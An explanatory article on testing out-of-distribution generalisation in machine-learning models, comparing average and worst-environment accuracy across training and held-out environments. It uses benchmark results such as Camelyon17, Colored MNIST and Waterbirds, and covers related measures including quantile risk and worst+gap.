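# Comparing average and worst-environment accuracy in training and held-out environments as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation

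## The plot, the environments and the terms

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict accurately on data from sources not used in its training. It matters because developers usually have data from a few places but users in many more. Developers commonly test it by scoring the model separately on each training source and on several other sources. They then compare the average and lowest scores of the two groups, usually as points on a plot.

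Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from changing real-world conditions, uses it to test whether a model trained on small patches of tissue from some of the hospitals can identify which patches from another hospital contain tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports scores for one such model, a standard image network trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 0.968 on those patches and 0.966 on other patches from the same hospitals, but 0.787 and 0.673 at the two remaining hospitals. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing scores about 0.5. The model got about one patch in thirty wrong at the training hospitals and one in three wrong at the worse of the new ones, a drop that could not be seen in the scores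 from the training hospitals.

### Environments, groups and shortcuts

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one wildlife camera or one level of a video game. Each environment e has a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is the input (a tissue patch) and y is the label (tumour or no tumour). The accuracy acc(f, e) is the probability that model f correctly labels a random example from e. A training environment is one whose examples the developer used to fit the model. A held-out environment is one whose examples the developer used neither to fit the model nor to choose which of the many versions saved during training to keep. In the Camelyon17 run, the developers chose that version using patches from the training hospitals, so the other two hospitals were held out.

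The network in that run was trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the standard definition, which is to choose the model f that minimises the average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures the error on one example. ERM pools the examples and does not use information about which hospital each one came from. The model can therefore use any feature that lowers the average loss, whether it is related to the disease or to the hospital.

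A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training environments but not in some others. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples. In a well-known case, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. A network could tell the two systems apart from the image alone almost without error. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital system reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that the rule ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Within a single third hospital, the rule would rank all patients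 equally, so its AUC would be 0.5.

The same thing can happen within one site. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* describes models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. When the training data from a centre contained only one type, the models made almost no errors on that type at that centre and more errors on the other, because they had associated the centre's image artefacts with the only label in its training data.

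A group is a subset of the data defined by attributes, often a label combined with a background feature, such as water birds photographed over land. Groups differ from environments because the same group can appear in both the training and test data. Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation, where the test environments are all new, from subpopulation shift, where every test group also occurs in training and only the proportions change.

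### Three scores

Training accuracy is measured on the examples used to fit the model, in-distribution accuracy on fresh examples from the training environments, and out-of-distribution accuracy on examples from held-out environments. The phrase "accuracy in the training environments" could mean either of the first two, which can differ greatly when a model has memorised its data. For the tumour classifier they differ by 0.002, but its accuracy drops by between 0.18 and 0.29 at a new hospital.

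Test examples from the training environments must be chosen carefully if they are to be fresh. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, draws its patches from the same Camelyon17 hospitals, each of which contributed only about ten slides of tissue. Patches from one slide can therefore land in both the training and the test portion, and a model can score higher by recognising the slide. For this reason, *PRISM* treats its in-distribution scores as an upper bound. Its scores for transfer between hospitals are unaffected, because two hospitals share no slides or patients. This kind of leak raises scores on the in-distribution axis of the plot but not on the other axis, so it makes the drop look larger than it is.

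### Four ways to pair the axes

For any one model, an environment is either a training environment or a held-out one, so the model cannot have both kinds of score in the same environment, such as a single hospital. A plot of training-environment scores against held-out-environment scores therefore needs another way to pair the two coordinates of each point. Researchers pair them by model, checkpoint, environment or group.

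Each model is one point on the plot. The horizontal coordinate is its average accuracy over the training environments, and the vertical coordinate is its average accuracy over the held-out environments. The same plot works with worst-environment accuracy on both axes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a procedure for the simplest case, with one distribution on each axis. It trains many models on samples from a single distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the training algorithm and the random seed, then tests each model on fresh examples from that distribution and on examples from a second one. Across 172 pairs of datasets, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) distinguishes four patterns: a clear functional relationship, a vertical line (models with similar in-distribution accuracy differ widely out of distribution), a horizontal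 line (in-distribution gains bring no out-of-distribution gains) and a shapeless cloud.

In-distribution and held-out accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, trained tumour classifiers on Camelyon17 with a penalty that discourages the model from encoding which hospital an image came from. As they strengthened the penalty, in-distribution accuracy fell and held-out accuracy rose, from 61.9% with no penalty to 72.7% at the setting they reported. They chose that setting after seeing the held-out scores, so the 72.7% may be too high, but the trend is clear enough.

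A plot can show one point per checkpoint, which is a saved state of one model partway through training. Joined in order, the points trace a path. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses such a path, saving a single image network's predictions every five passes through its training data, because this takes much less computation than training dozens of networks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) plots training, test and out-of-distribution accuracy against training steps. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that, midway through fine-tuning, models pre-trained on large datasets did better out of distribution than other models of equal in-distribution accuracy, but that this advantage had gone by the end of training. A good result from the middle of a run is therefore weak evidence about the finished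 model.

Plotting **one point per environment** requires leave-one-environment-out training. With N environments, the developer trains N models, each on all but one environment, and tests each model on the environment left out. Here f is the model trained on all N environments, and f₋ₑ is the model trained without environment e. The point for e has horizontal coordinate acc(f, e), measured on fresh examples, and vertical coordinate acc(f₋ₑ, e). Each point compares two models, but both can be tested on the same examples, so a hospital with difficult cases is difficult for both.

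Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the vertical coordinates for many datasets. One is PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in four styles. ERM scored 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, each time after training only on the other three styles. The average is 85.7%, and the score for every style differs from it by more than two points. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, point out that none of the N models is deployed, since a developer who has settled on a method will use it to train a new model on all N environments. Strictly, the plot is therefore evidence about the training method.

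In a plot with one point per group, the horizontal coordinate is accuracy on the group's training examples and the vertical coordinate is accuracy on its test examples. One model can supply both, because the group appears in training and only the test examples are new. Accuracy in the worst group can be far below overall accuracy. On a dataset of online comments, Koh and colleagues found that an ERM model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the worst group when they grouped comments by label and by the demographic identity mentioned. All of those identities occurred in training. This plot tests whether the model copes with new examples of familiar groups. It does not test new environments, so mistaking it for the per-environment plot would lead to an unsupported conclusion.

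### Reading the plot: models A and B

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains two models on data from the same four hospitals, then tests both on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from three held-out hospitals.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the four training environments | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.87 |
| Accuracy in the three held-out environments | 0.93, 0.92, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.85, 0.81 |
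| Average, training environments | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Average, held-out environments | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Worst, training environments | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Worst, held-out environments | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each average gives every hospital equal weight, whatever its size. On the plot of averages, A is at (0.95, 0.85) and B is at (0.87, 0.84). On the plot of worst scores, A is at (0.94, 0.70) and B is at (0.86, 0.81).

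Training and held-out accuracy are equal on the diagonal. A point below it represents a model that scores lower in the held-out environments, and its vertical distance from the line is the size of the drop. A drops by 0.10 on average accuracy and 0.24 on worst-environment accuracy, while B drops by 0.03 and 0.05, so B is much closer to the diagonal on both plots. A still has a slightly higher held-out average, but B's accuracy in its worst held-out hospital is much higher than A's. The choice between them depends on whether average or worst-environment accuracy matters more for the intended use.

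A poor model can lie on the diagonal, because random guessing gives the same accuracy in every environment. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues reject any measure that rewards a small gap alone. The height of the point shows how accurate the model would be for patients at a new hospital.

The diagonal also does not mark where changing environments has no effect, because the two axes usually use different test data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports results for an X-ray classifier trained at one American hospital and tested at other hospitals. Its AUC, averaged over the findings that each site shared with the training hospital, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, which puts Hanoi above the diagonal. The rise probably came from better labels rather than a better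 classifier. Five radiologists had agreed on the labels in Hanoi, while software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports.

The drop in accuracy can also overstate the effect of the shift. In an example from Koh and colleagues, software counts heads of wheat, and if the held-out regions plant more densely, the task there is harder for any model, even one trained in those regions. To avoid this problem, they keep the test data fixed and change the training data. On a dataset of cell images from separate laboratory batches, a model scored 35.9% in distribution and 29.9% on new batches. They then moved some images from the new batches into the training set, keeping its size the same, and accuracy on the remaining images from those batches was 39.8%. The new batches had an easier mix of cell types, so the original six-point drop understated the effect of not training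 on them, which was about ten points.

### The inference and its premises

People draw this plot in order to conclude something about places that are not on it. The inference runs: good scores in the training environments, matched by good scores in held-out ones, show that the model will work in new environments. For model B, it would take a developer from seven known hospitals to an eighth. The arithmetic alone does not get there. The step needs premises, and each of them can be false while the plot looks fine:

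1. The scores in the training environments come from fresh examples, so memorised answers do not inflate them.
2. Nobody used the held-out environments to fit, tune or select the model.
3. The new environments resemble the held-out ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put this as an assumption that environments are draws from one "meta-distribution", a distribution over environments. It is a claim about how the hospitals came to be in the study, and three hospitals that volunteered from one city may not satisfy it.
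4. The features behind the model's good scores still predict the label in the new environments. A shortcut that happens to work at the held-out hospitals as well will pass the check.
5. The label means the same thing everywhere. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, note that hospitals may differ in their criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, in which case the right answer for the same X-ray depends on where the patient is.
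6. There are enough held-out environments, and enough examples in each, for the scores to be more than luck. One hospital out of three accounts for nearly all of model A's drop.
7. The model under test is the one that will go into use, which leave-one-environment-out training does not provide.
8. The score measures what users need. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' classifier still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well, with an AUC above 0.82. At the alarm threshold set at the training hospital, though, the share of those patients it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

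## Average accuracy and worst-environment accuracy

Model A has higher average accuracy than model B over the held-out hospitals, but lower worst-environment accuracy. The order changes because worst-environment accuracy counts only the hospital where each model does worst.

### The two summaries and their questions

For a set of N environments, with acc(f, e) again standing for the accuracy of model f in environment e, the formulas are:

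- average accuracy = (1/N) Σ acc(f, e)
- worst-environment accuracy = min acc(f, e)

The sum and the minimum are taken over the environments in the set. Applying both formulas to the training environments and to the held-out environments gives the four accuracies to compare.

Average accuracy estimates how accurate the model will be in an environment drawn at random. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, write the corresponding average risk as the expected value of Rᵉ(f) when e is drawn from Q. Rᵉ(f) is the model's expected loss in environment e, and Q is the meta-distribution, which covers every environment the model might meet, such as every hospital that might buy it. If the loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, the risk is 1 minus the accuracy. When the held-out hospitals are random draws from Q, their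 average accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy at another hospital drawn from Q.

The worst score is the lowest accuracy a model has in any environment in a set. For model B, it is 0.81 across the three hospitals in the test. Extending it to all possible hospitals would require the highest value of Rᵉ(f) over all of them. Eastwood and colleagues point out that nobody can minimise this maximum from a finite sample without restricting how environments may differ.

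Adding a hospital to a study can raise or lower the average accuracy, but it can only lower the worst-hospital accuracy or leave it unchanged. The worst accuracy in a sample of hospitals is therefore never below the worst in the larger set they came from, and is usually above it. The same model tends to have a higher worst-hospital accuracy in a study of three hospitals than in a study of thirty.

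### Counting by environment or by example

An average can weight environments equally or examples equally. Suppose the three held-out hospitals contributed 1,000, 1,000 and 100 patients, and model A is least accurate at the smallest. Weighting patients equally raises A's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.91 and B's from 0.84 to 0.85. A's lead grows from one point to six because its worst hospital now carries about a twentieth of the weight instead of a third. The worst-hospital accuracies remain 0.70 for A and 0.81 for B.

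The difference can be much larger. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 47,621 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It divides them into six groups by race and income, and average and worst-group accuracy are calculated in the same way as they would be for environments. Lower-income white people make up 64% of the data, while two of the higher-income groups make up about 1% each. A rule that predicts the lower income for everyone is correct for about 76% of people. It is correct for everyone in the three lower-income groups and no one in the three higher-income groups, so its average accuracy over groups is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

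An ordinary network trained on this data with ERM did only slightly better than that rule. Konti and colleagues found that its score averaged 0.55 over the six groups, ranging from 0.08 in the worst group to nearly 1 in the best. Accuracy averaged over people rather than groups would have looked respectable.

Average accuracy can weight each example equally, which suits a question about the next patient, or each environment equally, which suits a question about the next hospital. A practical reason to weight environments equally in a test of generalisation is that the number of examples from each site in a benchmark often reflects how much data could be collected there, which has little to do with how many people the model will eventually serve.

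### How much failure an average allows

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, describe a model that makes no errors in three quarters of environments and gets every example wrong in the remaining quarter. Its average error is 0.25. A second model that gets a quarter of the examples wrong in every environment has the same average error, but its worst-environment error is 0.25 rather than 1.

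Dwork and colleagues separate such models by fixing a threshold τ and measuring the share of environments in which the error exceeds it. At τ = 0.3, their illustrative value, the share is 25% for the first model and zero for the second. Most of their paper is about how many environments a learner needs to see to keep this share small.

A low average error limits the share of environments with high error. Because errors cannot be negative, an average error of m means that at most m/τ of the environments can have an error above τ (Markov's inequality). For a threshold of 0.3, this limit is about 3% when the average error is 0.01, but 83% when it is 0.25, which is too weak to be much use. Only a very low average error therefore comes close to guaranteeing a low error in most environments.

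Results on Colored MNIST show the problem in trained models. Colored MNIST is a set of red and green handwritten digits that a model must sort into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Its designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the shape of the digit can reach 75% accuracy. The shortcut is colour, which agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) trained models on two of the environments at a time and tested them on the third. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the methods they tested. ARM learns to adapt to new environments. TCRI, their own method, is designed to separate features with a stable relation to the label from those whose relation changes.

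| Method | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| ARM | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| TCRI | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.0 |

ARM's average accuracy is four points higher than ERM's. Salaudeen and Koyejo trace the gain mainly to the first environment, where accuracy rose by ten points, compared with 0.2 in the third. A model using only colour would score 10% in the third environment, so ARM improved on ERM where the colour shortcut works, without relying less on it. ARM and TCRI have nearly the same average accuracy, but their worst-environment scores differ by 43 points.

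The same table shows that worst-environment accuracy also has a weakness, because a method can far outscore others on it while barely beating chance. Random guessing would beat ERM and ARM by 40 points on this measure, and TCRI beats random guessing by only three points. TCRI is also well behind ERM in the first two environments and far below the 75% that the shapes of the digits allow.

On a second dataset from the same paper, two methods change rank, as models A and B did, when they are compared by worst score instead of average. The task is to tell photographs of animate things from photographs of inanimate ones, and the source of the photographs is the shortcut. Group DRO, a method that trains hardest on whichever environment currently has the highest loss, averaged 57.6% with a worst score of 37.6%. A version of TCRI averaged 51.9% with a worst score of 49.6%. TCRI's worst score is 12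 points higher, but its three scores were 49.6%, 50.4% and 55.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%. A developer who ranked models by the worst score alone would pick one that had learned very little, so it helps to report the score from guessing beside the worst score.

### Adding the gap to the worst score

Hwang and colleagues propose a single number that uses both the worst score and the spread between environments. It starts from leave-one-environment-out errors, one for each of N environments. If r_max is the highest of these errors and r_min the lowest, then

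worst+gap = r_max + (r_max − r_min)/(N − 2),

and a lower value is better. With four environments the measure adds half the gap to the worst error, and with twelve it adds a tenth.

They motivate the extra term with another set of coloured digits. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90%, 85% and 80% of the images in three environments. A model that uses only colour has errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, while a model that uses only shape has an error of 0.25 in all three. The colour model has the lower worst error, 0.20 against 0.25. However, its worst+gap is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the shape model does better on that measure, with 0.25.

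The example depends on having only three environments. With five spread over the same range, the colour model scores 0.20 + 0.10/3 ≈ 0.23 and ranks first again. The measure treats additional environments of the same kind as stronger evidence that the extremes have already been observed, although in this example they have not been.

That confidence comes from the way Hwang and colleagues derive the formula. Their aim is to bound the highest error a model would make in any environment:

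1. Suppose the model's errors over all environments run from a to b.
2. Assume that the highest error among the N sampled environments is within (b − a)/N of b, and that the lowest is within (b − a)/N of a.
3. The sampled gap is then at least (b − a)(N − 2)/N, so b − a is at most N/(N − 2) times the sampled gap.
4. By step 2, b is at most r_max + (b − a)/N. Replacing b − a with the limit from step 3 gives b ≤ r_max + (r_max − r_min)/(N − 2).

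The argument depends on step 2, which assumes that the sampled extremes are close to the true ones. Even in a favourable case, where errors are spread evenly between a and b and four environments are drawn at random, both extremes are close enough only 43% of the time. The final inequality can hold when the assumption fails, but in this case it holds only about 70% of the time, which is low for an upper bound on the error. Dwork and colleagues' first model is a harder case. It fails in a quarter of environments, and 32% of the time a random sample of four includes none of them, which makes worst+gap exactly zero.

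The theorem concerns a single model, but the leave-one-environment-out errors come from N models. Hwang and colleagues link these models to the final one by assuming that training on an additional environment does not raise the worst error. This assumption is plausible, but even if it holds, the N errors still come from different models.

The measure may still rank methods well. To test this, they built 101 environments of coloured digits in which the rate of disagreement between colour and label ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Because they could test a model in all of them, they knew its true worst error. They then trained 14 algorithms on between 4 and 24 of the environments, in 12 arrangements. In each arrangement, they used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings by worst+gap and by average error with the ranking by true worst error. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree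 completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.91 for worst+gap and from −0.46 to 0.72 for the average, and it was higher for worst+gap in all 12 arrangements. In the arrangement that produced −0.46, colour pointed one way in five of the six environments and the other way in the sixth. Only the test on the sixth environment could expose a model that relied on colour, and its result made up one sixth of the average. Over three repeats of each arrangement, selecting by worst+gap found the algorithm with the lowest true worst error in 25 of 36 cases, and selecting by the average found it in 9.

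This experiment is good evidence that the average is a poor guide to the worst case. It is weaker evidence that worst+gap is a better measure of generalisation, because the experiment judges each measure against a worst error, and a measure built around the worst observed error should agree with that more closely than an average does. Someone who wanted the expected accuracy in a random environment would need to rank the measures against the mean over all 101 environments, which the experiment does not do.

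The advantage of worst+gap also shrinks on more ordinary images. Hwang and colleagues made 64 environments from PACS and another 64 from VLCS, a similar image dataset, by adding 15 kinds of corruption such as blur. In their main test on these environments, worst+gap was ahead in all 12 runs, but its average lead was 0.06, compared with 0.35 on the coloured digits.

It is also unclear whether the gap term is worth including. On the 101 digit environments, the worst error alone had an average correlation of 0.749 with the truth, compared with 0.720 for worst+gap. On coloured pictures of cats and dogs, the gap alone did best. On a third dataset, worst+gap did best, with 0.632 against 0.454 for the worst error and 0.460 for the gap. Worst+gap has the highest average across the three datasets, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which case applies. A developer who reports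 the worst score and the range separately gives readers the same information and lets them choose the weighting.

### Reporting a quantile

The usual argument against the worst score is that it depends on a single environment. That environment may have so few examples that its score is mostly noise, it may be hard for any model, or it may be so unusual that few users will ever meet anything like it. Konti and colleagues make the related point that, during training, Group DRO can give too much weight to small and noisy groups, which lowers average accuracy.

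Eastwood and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to report a quantile. Choose a share α, such as 90%. The α-quantile of the risk is the smallest number t such that the model's risk is at most t in at least a share α of environments:

t(α) = inf { t : Pr(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α }, with e drawn from Q.

Setting α to 0.5 gives the median environment, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments that have no chance of occurring. The quantile is the level of error that a fixed share of environments stay within, whereas Dwork and colleagues fix the level of error and measure how many environments exceed it.

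Results on a dataset of molecules show why the compromise is attractive. The dataset has 43,793 held-out environments, each containing only a few molecules. Eastwood and colleagues found that a model trained with ERM had an average loss of 0.051 and a loss of at most 0.49 in 99% of environments, but a loss of 16.04 in the worst one. With so few molecules in an environment, a single confident mistake can produce a loss that high. When they trained for a low 99% quantile instead, the worst loss fell to 7.16, while the 99% quantile fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. Comparing only the worst losses would make the second model look more than twice as good, although the two perform about the same in nearly every environment.

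ERM and quantile training are more evenly matched on a camera-trap dataset, in which the model identifies animals in photographs and 48 cameras are held out. The table compares the losses of ERM with those of a model that Eastwood and colleagues trained for a low 75% quantile.

| Loss over 48 held-out cameras (lower is better) | ERM | Trained for the 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.31 | 1.05 |
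| Median | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 90% quantile | 2.73 | 2.35 |
| Worst | 5.25 | 5.45 |

The second model is better on every summary measure except worst-environment accuracy, and that exception is due to one camera or perhaps two. Most people choosing between them would want the second model.

Quantiles need many environments, and Eastwood and colleagues say that they cannot be compared meaningfully on the common benchmarks with four or six. The ranking of models can also depend on the choice of α. With three hospitals, any α above two thirds returns the worst score, so model B is better than model A. For α up to two thirds, A is better, because its accuracy is at least 0.92 in two of the three hospitals, against 0.85 for B.

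A quantile also ignores failures that are rare enough. A 90% quantile is the same whether a model is mediocre or useless in the remaining tenth of hospitals. In Colored MNIST, the lowest score varied by less than a point between runs, and it was low because the model relied on a shortcut, not because the environment was hard. The same shortcut had raised the other two scores. Dropping an environment because it is unusual could therefore remove the only evidence of a fault. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that people in fields such as medicine could specify the level of robustness they need. That level should be set before anyone sees the scores, because a developer who chooses α afterwards can often choose which model ranks first.

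### The two numbers in recent papers

Recent papers commonly report both the average and the worst score. Konti and colleagues report both, along with the range between the best and worst groups, as means over ten training runs. On the income data, Group DRO had an average score of 0.70 and a worst score of 0.56, while their method had 0.71 and 0.61. All six groups occur in the training data, so these results don't test performance in new environments.

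The worst score also varies more between runs than the average does. For Konti and colleagues' method, the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 for the average and 0.06 for the worst score, and the latter is about the size of the method's lead over Group DRO. Comparing worst scores from a single run could easily rank the two methods in the wrong order.

Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, follow the same practice for a method of training image classifiers. A vision-language model, which can relate pictures to text, ranks the parts of each training image by their relevance to the task. The method then swaps the less relevant parts for parts of other images, so that the classifier cannot rely on them. Its average over groups was nearly the same as that of an older method called SagNet (80.43% against 80.46%), but its worst-group score was higher (65.28% against 62.07%). That lead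 is suggestive at most, because each method was run only three times and SagNet's standard deviation was 4.26 points.

Their combinations with other methods show that raising worst-environment accuracy sometimes, but not always, lowers average accuracy. Adding DFR, which refits a model's final layer on balanced data, lowered the average to 78.42% and raised the worst-environment score to 69.57%. Adding IRM, which penalises a model whose best final layer differs between environments, raised both, to 81.96% and 72.68%.

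Feng and colleagues took the worst-group score on each of four datasets and averaged the four scores. The 65.28% is that average, so some groups fall below it. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, their method's worst group scored 60.93%, while DFR on its own reached 84.05%. Readers need the separate result for each dataset to know how badly the method can do.

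## What accuracy on the training environments measures

A model's accuracy on its training examples is usually well above its accuracy in held-out environments. Part of this gap is overfitting, because the model has memorised training examples, and part arises because the held-out environment is harder for any model. Only the rest is failure to transfer, where the model does worse in the new environment than a model trained there would. Gaps of the same size can contain these three parts in very different proportions.

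### Splitting the drop

Splitting the drop takes four scores. A_train, A_in and A_out are the model's training, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A_ref is the accuracy of a reference model, which the developer trains on separate data from the held-out environment and tests on the same examples as the original model. Then

A_train − A_out = (A_train − A_in) + (A_in − A_ref) + (A_ref − A_out).

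This always holds, because A_in and A_ref cancel. With invented scores, it looks like this:

| Score | Accuracy | Fall from the row above | Cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.99 | | |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.93 | 0.06 | Overfitting |
| Reference model in the held-out environment | 0.84 | 0.09 | Harder environment |
| Original model in the held-out environment | 0.78 | 0.06 | Failure to transfer |

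Only 0.06 of the total 0.21 drop is failure to transfer. More training data or stronger regularisation (limits on how closely a model can fit its examples) might reduce the overfitting. The 0.09 would remain even if the developer had trained in the new environment, so reducing it might require sharper images or more reliable labels.

Using in-distribution accuracy as the horizontal axis removes overfitting from the comparison, but it does not separate differences in difficulty from failure to transfer. If the new environment is easier than the old ones, the difficulty term is negative and can completely hide a failure to transfer.

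### Reference models

Koh and colleagues discuss two kinds of reference model. The first is trained only on the held-out environments and, for a fair comparison, needs as many examples as the original model had. They don't use this kind for any of the ten WILDS datasets, because the training environments contain most of the data. The second is trained on a mixture of training and held-out environments, as in their test on cell images. They use this kind in their main comparison for four datasets, including one in which the model identifies land use from satellite images. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% with the original training data and 48.6% with the mixture, so failure to transfer accounted for at least 16 percentage points of the original model's error there.

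For the other datasets they use rougher comparisons. They divided the wildlife cameras at random between training and testing, so neither set should be harder, and in-distribution accuracy can substitute for the reference score. In the molecule dataset, each held-out environment contains a single molecule, which leaves nothing to train a reference model on. More generally, reference models are often missing because a developer with thousands of labelled images from a new hospital would usually add them to the training data, and the hospital would no longer be held out.

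Even a weak reference model can be informative. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues' models averaged 93.2% on other patches from the training hospitals and 71.0% on nine slides from a held-out hospital. Moving that hospital's tenth slide into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine to 82.9%. The 22.2-point drop splits into 10.3 points because the held-out slides are harder and 11.9 because the models failed to transfer. The 11.9 is probably too low, because one slide is a small sample of a hospital. The 10.3 may be too high, because the 93.2% comes from patches on the same slides as the training patches. Results varied widely over the ten runs, so the 11.9 has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

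Koh and colleagues report all four scores for a genetics problem that they left out of the benchmark. The task is to predict where the protein MAX binds to DNA in a given cell type, and each cell type is an environment. They trained on six cell types, tested on a seventh, and trained a reference model on that seventh type. The scores are average precision, in per cent, which is suited to tasks where positives are rare. The last three columns are differences between the scores.

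| Held-out cells | Training | In-distribution | Reference | Held-out | Overfitting | Difficulty | Failure to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| GM12878 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| K562 | 75.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 63.6 | 15.9 | −16.7 | 12.3 |

Liver and GM12878, a laboratory cell line, would be at almost the same point on a plot of in-distribution against held-out scores. Yet the liver model falls 12.6 points short of its reference, and the GM12878 model only 2.9. K562, another cell line, would lie above the diagonal, although its failure to transfer is about as large as liver's.

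These figures are approximate. The overfitting column may be too high, because Koh and colleagues removed most stretches of DNA without binding sites from the training data, and average precision tends to rise with the share of positives. The last column may be too low, because each reference model had data from one cell type rather than six. The figures also depend on the split. When the researchers used a different cell line to choose the model's settings, the held-out score for liver was 38.5, which makes the failure to transfer for liver 19.1 points.

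A reference model can also show that a gap between groups is not a failure to transfer. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians flagged by the model had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians flagged. When the model was trained only on stops of Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was nearly the same, at 13.1%. Police had stopped Black pedestrians on much weaker grounds. Those they stopped were five times less likely to have a weapon than the white pedestrians they stopped, which lowers the share of correct flags for any model.

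The largest set of such comparisons is for language models. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) collected data for seven tasks, each with five or six domains, such as reviews of different products. Using 21 models, they trained on one domain and tested on another over 14,000 times. They call A_in − A_out the source drop and A_ref − A_out the target drop, so the difference between the two is the difficulty term.

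If every domain serves equally often as the training and the held-out environment, the difficulty term averages zero, so the source and target drops have the same mean. The worst drops can still differ greatly. One model that wrote questions about a passage had an average drop of 0.00 points, a worst source drop of 4.43 and a worst target drop of 0.80. Its worst source drop was larger mostly because some domains were harder, not because the model transferred badly to them. For a model that classified reviews as positive or negative, the worst target drop was the larger of the two, at 19.82 points compared with 13.92 for the worst source drop.

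Calderon and colleagues found that difficulty explains much more of the variation in the source drop than in the target drop, but this is partly because the source drop includes the difficulty term. Their correlations are better evidence that a model's score in a new domain depended much more on that domain's difficulty than on the model's score in the domain it was fine-tuned on. The correlation between the model's scores in the two domains was weak, from −0.28 to 0.31 depending on the task. The correlation between the reference score and the score in the new domain was at least 0.68 in five of the seven tasks.

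### When every model scores 100%

A model can overfit severely on one group even when its average accuracy shows little sign of overfitting. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on two image datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

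The same groups occur in the training and test data, so a drop within one group is all overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, whose objective is

min over f of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
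|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0 | 60.0 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on weights | ERM | 35.7 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Strong penalty on weights | Group DRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
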